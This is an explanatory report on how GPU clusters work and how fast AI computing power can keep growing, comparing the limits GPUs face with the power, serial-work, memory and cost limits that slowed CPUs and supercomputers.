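# Limits of GPU Clusters and the Future Growth of AI Computing Power

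## What are GPU clusters, and how is their growth measured?

A GPU cluster is a group of graphics processing units (GPUs) connected by fast links so that they can work on one task together. Each GPU runs thousands of simple calculations in parallel. Companies use clusters to train artificial-intelligence models and to run them for users. The largest clusters hold hundreds of thousands of chips. Unless a difference between them matters, "GPU" in this report also covers Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, which are not graphics chips but do the same work in the same kind of cluster.

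Most ordinary software runs on a different chip, the central processing unit or CPU. CPU speed grew exponentially for decades until the mid-2000s, when growth slowed sharply, in large part because smaller transistors no longer ran faster at constant power (the end of Dennard scaling). Heavy computation moved to GPUs. According to Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), an estimate for the research nonprofit Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Will the growth of GPU clusters slow as the growth of CPU speed did?

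How growth is measured depends partly on whether it refers to the speed of chips, the number companies buy, or the number used in a single training run. Companies could keep buying more chips even if chips stopped getting faster or no single training run could use them all.

### Why neural networks run on GPUs

A CPU runs one sequence of instructions, called a thread, as fast as possible, and can run a few tens of threads at once. A GPU runs thousands at once, each more slowly, but gets far more done in total. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its programming guide attributes the difference to how the chips' transistors are used. CPUs use more of them for caches (small, fast stores of recently used data) and for the circuitry that selects the next instruction, while GPUs use more for arithmetic. A GPU is therefore faster only when a task contains thousands of calculations that do not need each other's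 results. GPUs were first used for graphics, where a chip can work out the colour of one pixel without knowing the colour of the next. In 2006 NVIDIA, the largest designer of these chips, released CUDA, a software platform that let programmers use its GPUs for other kinds of work.

Neural networks turned out to be an excellent fit for GPUs. A network consists of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. Every number in the new list is a weighted sum of the numbers in the old one, and training adjusts the weights. If the weights form a table, or matrix, then a layer multiplies a list by a matrix. When the network processes many pieces of text at once, their lists form a second matrix, and the layer multiplies the two matrices. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, say GPUs suit AI better than CPUs do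 because the core of the work reduces to multiplying matrices and vectors. The other steps take up little of the arithmetic.

Suppose B pieces of text go through a layer with D inputs and F outputs. The result has B × F entries. Each entry takes D multiplications and about D additions, so the whole layer takes about 2 × B × D × F operations. No entry depends on any other, so a GPU's cores can compute them in any order.

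The same freedom lets several chips share one multiplication. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), an online textbook by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, works through an example with two chips. Each chip takes half of the inputs and the corresponding weights, and computes half of every weighted sum. The chips then send each other their partial sums and add them up. This halves the time spent on arithmetic but adds an exchange that a single chip doesn't need. At the speeds assumed in the example (197 trillion operations per second on each chip and 45 gigabytes per second between them), the arithmetic takes longer than the exchange only if each sum has more than about 8,755 inputs. With fewer inputs, the chips are idle part of the time while they wait for the exchange.

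### A cluster from the inside out

Engineers usually describe a cluster by its layers: the chip, the node (a server or rack whose chips share very fast links) and the "scale-out" network that joins the nodes. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) uses these terms.

NVIDIA's H100 is the standard example of the chip. Its main version has 80 billion transistors and 132 "streaming multiprocessors", which are groups of small processing cores (NVIDIA, 2022). Each multiprocessor also contains four tensor cores, which only do matrix multiplication. The first tensor cores, from 2017, could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add a third in one clock cycle, a total of 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Later generations take larger matrices.

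An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside its processor, in stacks of chips that hold the weights and feed them to the cores. Each second, it can read about 3.35 trillion bytes from this memory and do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations, so it must do about 295 operations per byte fetched to keep its cores busy. The number of operations a task needs per byte is called its arithmetic intensity. Large matrix multiplications far exceed this threshold because the chip uses each number many times. Multiplying two square matrices 8,000 numbers wide takes about a trillion operations on 384 million bytes of data, or about 2,700 per byte. Multiplying two lists item by item and summing the results takes only half an operation per byte, so the cores would spend nearly all their time idle while data arrived from memory.

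A typical server holds eight GPUs. NVIDIA's link, NVLink, gives each H100 a total bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second to the other GPUs in its server, seven times what the ordinary connector inside a computer offers. Newer designs extend NVLink across a whole rack, as in the GB200 NVL72, which has 72 GPUs. One reason, according to *GPUs for LLMs*, a set of notes on the same textbook, is that the B200 chip computes more than twice as fast as the H100, while the network link between ordinary servers is no faster.

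Data travels much more slowly outside the node, where it passes through network cards, cables and switches. According to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, AMD's MI325X reads its own memory at 6,000 gigabytes per second and exchanges data with the other chips in an eight-chip server at 448. Its network link carries 50 gigabytes per second (400 gigabits). Each step outward is therefore roughly ten times slower, and much of the skill in running a large cluster lies in arranging the work so that little data has to cross the slower links.

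The data centre houses the cluster and supplies its power and cooling. It typically draws about twice as much electricity as the rated maximum of the AI chips inside it. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, a site in Tennessee, had the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024, when it was the largest in the world.

### Units of computing power

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that can include fractions. The amount of computation in a task is counted in FLOP. A machine's speed is given in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it does per second. The two units are easy to confuse because they are often written "FLOPs" and "FLOPS". Chips often multiply and add in a single instruction, which the notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* count as two FLOP. Manufacturers count the same way when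 they quote chip speeds.

A chip's quoted speed is meaningful only alongside its number format, the count of bits the chip uses for each number. NVIDIA's launch figures for the H100's tensor cores, rounded and preliminary, were 60 trillion operations per second with 64-bit numbers, 500 trillion with 32 bits, 1,000 trillion with 16 and 2,000 trillion with 8. Comparing an old chip at 16 bits with a new one at 8 would therefore show a doubling that didn't come from faster circuits. Data sheets also often print a figure twice as high, which applies only when at least half the numbers in each group of four are zero. The "dense" figure, which doesn't have that condition, is the right one for comparisons.

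These are all peak speeds, which a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit worked on every clock cycle. Del Sozzo and colleagues use peak speeds in their study of GPU progress because they can be compared across products and over many years, unlike the results of any single practical test. Real work runs slower, and utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful work. How To Scale Your Model puts an H100's usual maximum utilisation at 80 to 85 percent. Long training runs on many chips have lower utilisation because the chips also lose time to communication and faults.

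Training compute, the total number of FLOP that go into one model, follows from these definitions. Take 100,000 H100s running for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, with 16-bit numbers, and assume a utilisation of 40 percent:

100,000 chips × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10⁶ s ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

For comparison, Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the highest training compute estimate for any model was about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The imaginary cluster would need nine months to reach that total. Researchers often estimate training compute this way when a company publishes its hardware but not the total, and an error in any of the four factors carries over directly to the result. About half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models.

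Price-performance is the computing speed a dollar buys, normally calculated as a chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its inflation-adjusted price. (Del Sozzo and colleagues don't adjust for inflation, so their per-dollar figures improve slightly more slowly than adjusted ones would.) Price-performance can improve even as chips get more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), NVIDIA's leading chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, six times as much, but the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The measure leaves out the cost of the servers, the network and the building. The total work a dollar buys over a chip's life also depends on how long the chip lasts, how busy it is and what its electricity costs.

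To add up chips of different kinds, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit performance by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Older chips count for less than one each, so Epoch's estimate of 147,645 A100s sold in early 2022 comes to 46,554 H100-equivalents.

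Counting operations per second ignores memory and the links between chips, which can change the measured growth a good deal. Jason Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measured the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks step by step) with an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. Capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index but only 2.6-fold when counted in 8-bit operations, so the chips were also improving in ways that operations per second do not capture.

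### From growth rates to doubling times

Some authors give growth as a factor per year and others as a doubling time. If a quantity multiplies by g every year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln g years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 2.5 times a year, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.916, or 0.76 years, about nine months. At 1.49 times a year, it is about 1.7 years. As a percentage, growth of 2.5 times a year is an increase of 150 percent, not 250.

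| Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 times | 2 years | 6.6 years | 5.7-fold |
| 1.49 times | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | 7.3-fold |
| 2.5 times | 9 months | 2.5 years | 98-fold |
| 4.3 times | 6 months | 1.6 years | 1,470-fold |

Small differences in the yearly growth factor compound into very large ones over time, so the factor needs to be estimated precisely. Researchers usually plot the logarithm of the quantity against time and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the growth rate. With few data points, many slopes fit about equally well. When Epoch AI did this in 2022 for the price-performance of 91 GPUs at 16 bits, it got a doubling time of 2.3 years, with a 95 percent range from 1.7 to 3.6. A straight line also has a constant slope, so it can fail to show a recent slowdown when most of the data come from earlier years.

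### Five quantities that people confuse

"AI computing power is growing several-fold a year" could refer to any of these:

- Speed per chip is the peak FLOP/s of one chip in a stated number format. It depends on transistors, chip design, heat and memory.
- Speed per dollar is price-performance. It can stall while chips get faster, if their makers raise prices just as quickly.
- Computing power sold each year, in H100-equivalents, is the number of chips sold times their speed. Factories, memory makers and buyers' budgets all bear on it.
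- Total installed computing power is everything sold so far, less what has gone out of service. All of it needs electricity and a building.
- Training compute of the largest model is an amount of work in FLOP. It depends on how many chips can usefully cooperate on one run, and for how long.

Sales and the installed total are the measures most often confused, because under steady growth they rise at the same rate. When sales growth changes, their rates differ. Suppose sales have grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time and no chip ever retires. The latest year's sales then make up 60 percent of everything installed. If sales stay at that level from then on, the installed total still grows 1.6-fold in the next year and almost 1.4-fold in the year after. Someone tracking only the total could therefore miss that sales had stopped growing.

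Training compute can also grow faster than total installed computing power, but only for a while. According to Our World in Data, the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. That is much faster than chip sales have grown since 2024. Developers can sustain such a gap by using a larger share of the world's chips for one run, running it for longer, or getting more out of each chip. But that share cannot exceed 100 percent, and few companies will wait years for a model, so in the long run the largest training run cannot grow faster than the installed total.

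## What stopped CPUs and CPU clusters from getting faster as they once did?

CPUs stopped getting faster at their old rate mainly because they got too hot. Chipmakers responded by putting several cores on each chip, which helps only when a program's work can be split among them. Supercomputers, which combine thousands of chips, kept getting faster at a rapid rate for about eight more years, then slowed too.

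### Dennard scaling and its end

A chip turns almost all its electricity into heat, and a cooling system can remove only so much heat from each square millimetre. How fast a chip can run therefore depends on how much power its transistors need. A transistor is a switch, and each switching charges or discharges a tiny store of electric charge. The power this takes is

P = α × C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (the charge stored per volt), V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency and α is the share of the circuit that switches in each cycle.

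In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM calculated that shrinking every dimension of a transistor by a factor k, and lowering the voltage by the same factor, reduces its capacitance to 1/k and lets the clock run k times faster. Power per transistor is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency, so it falls to 1/k × 1/k² × k, or 1/k². The transistor's area also falls to 1/k², so each square millimetre holds k² times as many transistors, all running k times faster, and gives off no more heat than before.

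Each new generation of chips shrank a transistor's length and width by a factor of about 1.4, which halved its area. According to *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022), clock frequency rose about 40 percent per generation before 2000. Designers gained another 41 percent in performance by using the extra transistors to build better cores. Together these gains nearly doubled performance each generation, and old programs ran faster without changes.

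Around 2005, supply voltage stopped falling as fast as Dennard's rule required. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they must lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. But some current leaks through a transistor even when it is off, and at room temperature this leakage can grow as much as tenfold for every 0.06 volts taken off the threshold. Leakage was too small to matter in 1974, but thirty years later it wasted a noticeable share of a chip's power. *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) sets aside 20 percent of the power budget for leakage. In the more cautious of its two projections, voltage falls by only 16 percent between the 45-nanometre and 8-nanometre generations, whereas Dennard's rule would have required 82 percent.

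The table shows what one shrink by a factor k does with and without the fall in voltage.

| | Dennard scaling | Voltage fixed, clock still rising | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/k | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage | 1/k | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency | k | k | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 | 1/k |
| Transistors per mm² | k² | k² | k² |
| Power per mm² | 1 | k² | k |

With k at 1.4, a chip's heat per square millimetre would double each generation if its clock kept rising, and would grow 1.4-fold even if its clock stayed fixed.

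Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, as Constantin notes in *The Transistor Cliff*. Intel's Core i7-965, from 2008, ran at 3.2 gigahertz. Had clock speeds kept rising 40 percent every two years, its successors would now run at about 66 gigahertz. The processors in the ten fastest supercomputers of June 2026 run at between 1.55 and 3.1 gigahertz, according to *Highlights* (2026) from TOP500, the project that ranks them.

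*Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) describes how cooling had begun to dominate the cost and performance of computers by 2005, and the industry turned to chips with several cores. Slower cores do more work per watt. On the curve that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues fitted to Intel and AMD chips of the time, a core that scores 40 on a standard speed test needs about 30 watts, while four cores that score 10 each need about 16 watts in total.

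### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Four slow cores match one fast core only if the program can keep all four busy. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that most programs could not do this for many processors, because some of their steps have to happen in sequence. "Overhead alone would then place an upper limit on throughput", Amdahl wrote, in a passage quoted by *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017). Amdahl's law puts the argument as a formula. If a share f of the work can run in parallel, N processors finish the job faster by a factor of

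speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor, and 5 of those hours are serial work. Twenty processors finish it in 9.75 hours (10.3 times faster), a hundred in 5.95 hours (16.8 times), and a thousand in 5.1 hours (19.6 times). The last 900 processors save only 51 minutes. The job takes at least 5 hours on any number of processors, so the speed-up can't exceed 20.

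John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories replied in 1988 that people who get a bigger machine rarely run the same job on it. A weather service with more processors uses a finer grid and still publishes its forecast at the same hour. Suppose a job takes an hour on 100 processors, with 3 minutes of serial work and 57 minutes of parallel work. One processor would need 3 + 57 × 100 = 5,703 minutes, which is 95 times as long. In general,

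speed-up = N − s × (N − 1)

where s is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine. This has no ceiling. Gustafson's group had measured speed-ups of more than 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors.

The two formulas agree. Serial work is 5 percent of the hour on the parallel machine, but only 0.05 percent of the 5,703 minutes on a single processor, and Amdahl's law with that smaller share also gives a speedup of 95. The benefit of adding processors depends on whether the serial part stays the same size as the problem grows. In climate models it grows too, because a finer grid needs shorter time steps, and each step needs the result of the one before. *Climbing down Charney's ladder* (2020), a paper on climate computing, cites an analysis showing that a global model detailed enough to represent clouds could need an entire exascale machine (one that does a billion billion operations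 per second) to simulate one year per day. Neural-network training also consists of steps in sequence, so the same question applies to GPU clusters.

### Dark silicon

Extra cores also add heat. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles and the power per transistor falls by less than half, the chip cannot run them all at once. In the 2013 MIRI interview *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, Esmaeilzadeh defines dark silicon as the fraction of a chip that must stay off at all times because of power limits.

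In 2011, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues estimated how much dark silicon there would be and how much faster multicore chips could still get. They used data on more than 150 processors to find the least power and area that a core of a given speed needs. They projected these figures over five chip generations, down to 8 nanometres, using both the industry's own roadmap and more cautious assumptions. For each generation, they modelled a chip with a fixed area and 125 watts for its cores, adding cores until power or space ran out or more cores brought little benefit. They then calculated how fast the chip would run twelve test programs.

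Doubling performance every generation would have made chips 32 times as fast. The average speed-up was only 7.9 times under the roadmap's assumptions and 3.7 times, or about 14 percent a year, under the cautious assumptions. With the roadmap's figures, 21 percent of the chip had to stay powered off at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8. GPU-like chips did worse than CPUs on these programs, averaging a speed-up of 2.7 times at best.

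Serial work limited speed as much as power did. The share of work that could run in parallel ranged from 75 to 99.99 percent across the programs. Even when power could rise to 500 watts, eight of the twelve programs ran no more than ten times faster. With the original power limit and the parallel share set to 99 percent, most programs ran only about 15 times faster.

*Hurdles on the road to AGI* (2026), a set of slides by the Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy, dates the flattening of CPU performance to about 2012, which fits the forecast. AI chips have done far better than the forecast for GPU-like designs, but they don't meet its assumptions. An H100 can draw 700 watts, its tensor cores are specialised circuits, which the model left out, and matrix multiplication is almost entirely parallel. The study included one test of this kind, on a graphics task called ray tracing, in which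 the best 8-nanometre chip had 4,864 cores and only 8 percent of it was dark.

### The gap between processor and memory

A core with enough power can still be idle if its data arrive too slowly. Constantin reports that over 20 years, peak FLOP/s grew 90,000-fold (77 percent a year), while memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, grew 30-fold (19 percent a year).

Latency, the delay before requested data arrive, is a separate problem. In the model that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues built around an Intel chip, a core waits 3 clock cycles for data from its nearest cache, 20 for the next cache and 426 for main memory. If one instruction in a hundred has to wait for main memory and the core otherwise completes one per cycle, the average rises to about 5.3 cycles per instruction, and the core is idle four-fifths of the time.

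A core can fill that time by switching to another thread whose data have already arrived. In this example six threads would keep it busy, and GPUs use thousands of threads for the same purpose. But more threads request more data, so this works only until they use up the memory's bandwidth. GPU makers have raised bandwidth with stacked memory, though Hennessy points out that stacking does not reduce latency.

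Fetching data also takes far more energy than calculating with it. According to Hennessy's 2016 figures, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules, while fetching data from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600. A program that keeps fetching data from main memory therefore uses most of its energy on moving data.

### Supercomputers after 2013

Researchers who wanted more speed than one chip could provide had long used many chips at once. The TOP500 project has listed the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. It ranks them by the High Performance Linpack (HPL) benchmark, in which a machine solves a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. Operators can choose the size of the problem, so a bigger machine can solve a bigger problem, as in Gustafson's argument.

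| List | Combined speed of all 500 (exaflop/s) | Growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 0.0000012 | |
| June 2013 | 0.22 | 1.84 times |
| November 2020 | 2.43 | 1.38 times |
| November 2026 | 19.57 | 1.42 times |

The combined speed of the computers on the TOP500 list doubled about every 14 months for the first twenty years, and has taken about two years to double since then. *Green HPC* (2024) finds a clear break in the second half of 2013, and *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) finds that growth since the break has matched Moore's law. At the earlier rate, the November 2026 list would have totalled about 780 exaflop/s, forty times the actual figure. Growth has been even slower at the bottom of the list, where the speed needed to qualify has risen only about 14 percent a year since 2020. The 2020 figure for combined speed comes from TOP500 (2020),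 and the latest from ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

Power is one reason CPU clusters stopped getting faster as they once did. In June 2026 the four fastest machines drew between 25 and 42 megawatts each. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, draws about as much power as Japan's older Fugaku and is four times as fast, so the gain came from better efficiency. A laboratory that wants its computing power to grow faster than efficiency improves needs more electricity.

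Money also limits how often laboratories can replace their machines. The US government's contracts for El Capitan and for Frontier, in Tennessee, were worth about $600 million each. Few public laboratories can spend that much every few years, so most keep their machines longer. *China's Tianhe-2 Remains Atop List of World's Fastest Systems* (eWeek, 2015) reported that turnover among the top systems had been slowing since 2008, according to the TOP500 list's organisers. The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). At that rate, with two lists a year, replacing all 500 would take more than nine years.

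Demand from AI companies may have added to the slowdown. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the low number of new systems to AI data centres taking up the new hardware. Many of those data centres are not on the TOP500 list. Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, has a peak of 6 exaflop/s at NVIDIA's launch figure for 64-bit numbers, more than twice the peak of the machine that leads the list today. Machines with higher peak speeds were clearly possible, so the slowdown in the TOP500 is probably due more to the budgets of public laboratories than to a technical limit.

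The supercomputers that kept improving did so mostly by using GPUs. In 2010, China's Tianhe-1A became the first GPU machine to lead the list. By June 2026, eight of the top ten used GPUs and supplied 7.2 of the group's 9.9 exaflop/s. In the whole November list, 58 percent of systems had GPUs or similar accelerators. The gain was largely in energy efficiency. By Hennessy's figures, a fast CPU core uses 20 to 40 picojoules to handle each instruction, several times the energy of the multiplication itself, whereas a GPU applies one instruction to many numbers at once.

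The current leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, is an exception. *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking* (Ma, 2026) reports that it is the first machine to exceed 2 exaflop/s on CPUs alone. But its processors are very different from the CPUs of 2005, with 304 cores each, running at 1.55 gigahertz. The machine has 45,360 of these processors and draws about 930 watts for each one, including memory and network. On a version of the benchmark that allows lower-precision numbers, which AI uses, LineShine reaches 7.9 exaflop/s, still well behind the 16.7 exaflop/s of El Capitan, a GPU machine.

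All these machines are much slower when they have to move more data. Communication limited the top machines on HPL before 2010, but computing speed has limited them since 2015, according to *Re-evaluating scaling methods for distributed parallel systems* (2020). Another benchmark, HPCG, uses each number only a few times before fetching the next, and LineShine reaches 0.022 exaflop/s on it, one percent of its HPL speed. LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG.

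### Five limits to test GPU clusters against

CPUs and supercomputers ran into power, serial work, data movement and cost. Failures become a problem in any machine with enough parts. Each of the five would show up differently in a GPU cluster:

- Power: if the number of operations per joule grows more slowly than total computing speed, electricity use has to rise to make up the difference. Chips then need more cooling, and data centres need larger grid connections.
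- Serial work: extra chips stop shortening a training run once most of the remaining time goes to steps that have to wait for each other. More chips can still help if developers have a larger model to train, as in Gustafson's reply, unless the larger model also needs more steps in sequence.
- Data movement: utilisation falls as a cluster grows, because chips spend more of their time waiting for memory or for each other.
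- Failures: if each chip fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 100,000 has a failure about every 26 minutes. A job that needs every chip at once would stop each time.
- Cost: when price-performance improves slowly, fast growth in computing power requires fast growth in spending. This limit can stop growth even if engineers know how to build a larger cluster and have the power to run it.

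## What did the move to GPUs gain, and which gains cannot be repeated?

Between 2012 and 2024, the peak speed of NVIDIA's leading chip on AI arithmetic rose about 5,000-fold. Better manufacturing contributed only a factor of three. Most of the rest came from using numbers with fewer bits and from packing more arithmetic into each instruction, and neither can go much further. Since 2022, the speed of NVIDIA's chips in 16-bit arithmetic has grown only about as fast as their transistor count.

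### NVIDIA's data-centre chips from 2006 to 2026

Before 2006, NVIDIA's chips had separate circuits for different graphics jobs, such as positioning shapes and colouring pixels. Its Tesla design that year replaced them with many identical cores that could do any of these jobs, and therefore other arithmetic too.

Simple cores save energy because a CPU uses most of its energy on things other than arithmetic. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a set of slides by NVIDIA's chief scientist, puts the energy of one instruction on an ARM A15, a small CPU, at 250 picojoules. The arithmetic in a 16-bit addition takes only 0.032 picojoules, about one part in 8,000. GPU cores avoid much of the overhead because they don't predict which instruction comes next. A GPU still uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch its inputs, while a 16-bit multiply-and-add takes only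 1.5.

In 2016 the Pascal design added 16-bit arithmetic. Neural networks tolerate rounding well, so they rarely need the 32-bit numbers used on earlier chips. A 16-bit number takes half the memory and half the energy to move. Multiplication saves even more, because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the bits cuts the work to about a quarter. In Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit ones takes 0.2.

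Pascal also introduced high-bandwidth memory to the line. The fastest Pascal chip could read 732 gigabytes per second, more than twice the rate of any chip of the previous design, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. But chips with high-bandwidth memory held only 16 gigabytes at first, while a chip with ordinary graphics memory could hold 32.

NVIDIA added tensor cores in 2017 with its Volta design. Each tensor-core instruction replaces 64 multiply-and-adds, so the chip spends the 30 picojoules of overhead once instead of 64 times. AMD, NVIDIA's main rival, had no such circuits in 2017, and its best chip was a fifth as fast as NVIDIA's in 16-bit arithmetic. AMD added its own version in 2020, and by 2025 its best chip was 12 percent faster than NVIDIA's.

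The Ampere design of 2020 could skip multiplications by zero, but only in networks pruned to a fixed pattern. A developer sets the two smallest of every four weights to zero and retrains the network so that the remaining weights make up for the loss. The chip stores only these weights and their positions, uses the positions to select the matching inputs, and does half as many multiplications.

Hopper, the design behind the H100, added support for 8-bit floating-point numbers in 2022. It also has a unit that copies blocks of data while the cores keep calculating. Blackwell added support for 4-bit numbers in 2024 and put two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package. The machines that print chips can expose only a limited area at a time, and NVIDIA's largest dies were already close to that limit, so a bigger chip had to consist of several pieces. NVIDIA had sold boards with two GPU dies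 as early as 2012, but the connection between them was slow. Blackwell's link is fast enough for software to treat the pair as one GPU.

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, which would normally be too few. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format compensates by giving each group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, so a group of small numbers can use all 16 values for small numbers. Clipping rare extreme values to less extreme ones also helps, because it leaves more of the 16 values for the range where most numbers lie. Dally (2026) said in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a lecture in Singapore, that this clipping makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6.

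NVIDIA has made room for some of these changes by cutting back other parts of the chip. The B300, its top chip of 2025, has so few 64-bit units that AMD's equivalent is 63 times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic. Scientists who simulate weather or materials often need that precision, but AI developers, who buy far more chips, don't.

### How fast GPUs improved

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group collected the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They fitted a constant growth rate to each measure, using peak speeds that exclude the speedup from skipping zeros. For chips too old to have 16-bit circuits, they used the 32-bit speed, since that is how those chips would have run 16-bit work. For chips with tensor cores for a given format, they used the tensor-core speed.

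| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 years |
| 64-bit speed | 20 to 40% | 2.05 to 3.79 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years |
| Rated power | 5% | about 15 years |

The 64-bit range reflects two groups of chips, those with many 64-bit units and those with few. Power also rose faster at the top of the range than on average. For the best chip of each year, rated power grew 8.6 percent a year, from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025, and 16-bit speed grew 69 percent a year.

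Memory speed has grown more slowly than computing speed on GPUs, as it did on CPUs. The number of 16-bit operations a chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte from memory has grown 32.5 percent a year, doubling about every two and a half years. As a result, a program that kept an older chip fully busy may leave a newer one waiting for data.

The 62 percent figure depends heavily on whether tensor cores share a trend line with ordinary cores. Two earlier studies by Epoch AI put them on separate lines and found that 16-bit speed grew 36 percent a year. Epoch AI also covered more kinds of chip, 170 in all, which explains part of the gap. Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT argue that the two kinds of core belong on one line because they compete for the same space on a chip, so NVIDIA can trade one for the other. That is a good reason to use one line when measuring past progress but a weaker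 one when projecting the trend forward, because the arrival of tensor cores happened only once yet steepens the fitted line for the whole period. They themselves doubt that their trends will continue, since many of the gains came from "short-term solutions" such as lower precision and extra dies.

### Huang's law mixes number formats

In 2018 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's GPUs had sped up molecular simulations 25-fold in five years, against tenfold for Moore's law, and spoke of "a new law" (The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*). People soon called this trend Huang's law. In the version Huang presented in 2024, the speed of AI computation had risen a thousandfold in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the 2016 P100 to 20,000 trillion on the 2024 B200, which implies a doubling time of about 0.8 years.

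Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the two figures are for different kinds of operations. The P100 figure is for operations on 16-bit numbers, while the B200 figure is for operations on 4-bit numbers, half of which are multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The researchers consider the trend especially misleading as a forecast because NVIDIA cannot keep cutting the number of bits.

The B200's figure can be roughly corrected by dividing it by four for the change of format, since halving the bits usually doubles the speed, and by two for the skipped zeros. That leaves about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 130 times the P100's speed. The second die accounts for a factor of two. The first tensor cores account for about six, judging by the increase from 21 to 125 trillion between the P100 and Volta's V100, which NVIDIA made with the same generation of manufacturing. The remaining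 gain is 11-fold in eight years, or about 35 percent a year, which is almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

### Where the thousandfold gain came from

Dally has broken down NVIDIA's progress twice, in slides from 2023 and a lecture from 2026. The slides run from the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, to the H100, at 4,000 trillion. The lecture extends the comparison to Blackwell.

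| Source of the gain | To the H100 (ten years) | To Blackwell (twelve years) | Can it happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 | At most two more halvings |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | about 13 | Hardly |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 | Yes, but slowly |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 | Perhaps once more |
| Two dies per package | none | 2 | Yes, with more silicon |
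| All together | 1,000 | 5,000 | |

The factors in the first column multiply to 1,000. Dally gave no figure for complex instructions in the lecture, so the 13 was calculated by dividing 5,000 by the product of the other four factors.

Dally's energy figures can be used to check how much complex instructions contributed. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses 31.5 picojoules including overhead, or about 16 per operation. A tensor-core instruction uses 110 picojoules for the arithmetic and 30 for overhead, or 1.1 per operation. This is a 14-fold saving, close to Dally's figure of 12.5. Little further gain is possible because overhead in the GPUs NVIDIA now ships is about 11 percent, and eliminating it entirely would make them only about 12 percent more efficient.

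Manufacturing is the only source that has produced gains year after year, but they have been small. Both of Dally's figures work out at just under 10 percent a year. By Dally's account, the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three between the 28-nanometre and 4-nanometre generations. That spacing matters more than the sevenfold drop in the sizes used to name the generations. Dally expects smaller and smaller gains from future generations.

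NVIDIA could add more dies again, putting four in a package instead of two, but four dies need about twice as much silicon and electricity. This makes the chip faster but doesn't provide much more computation per dollar or per watt. Dally said of Blackwell's second die that NVIDIA "kind of cheated a little bit", and he puts the real gain per GPU at 2,500-fold.

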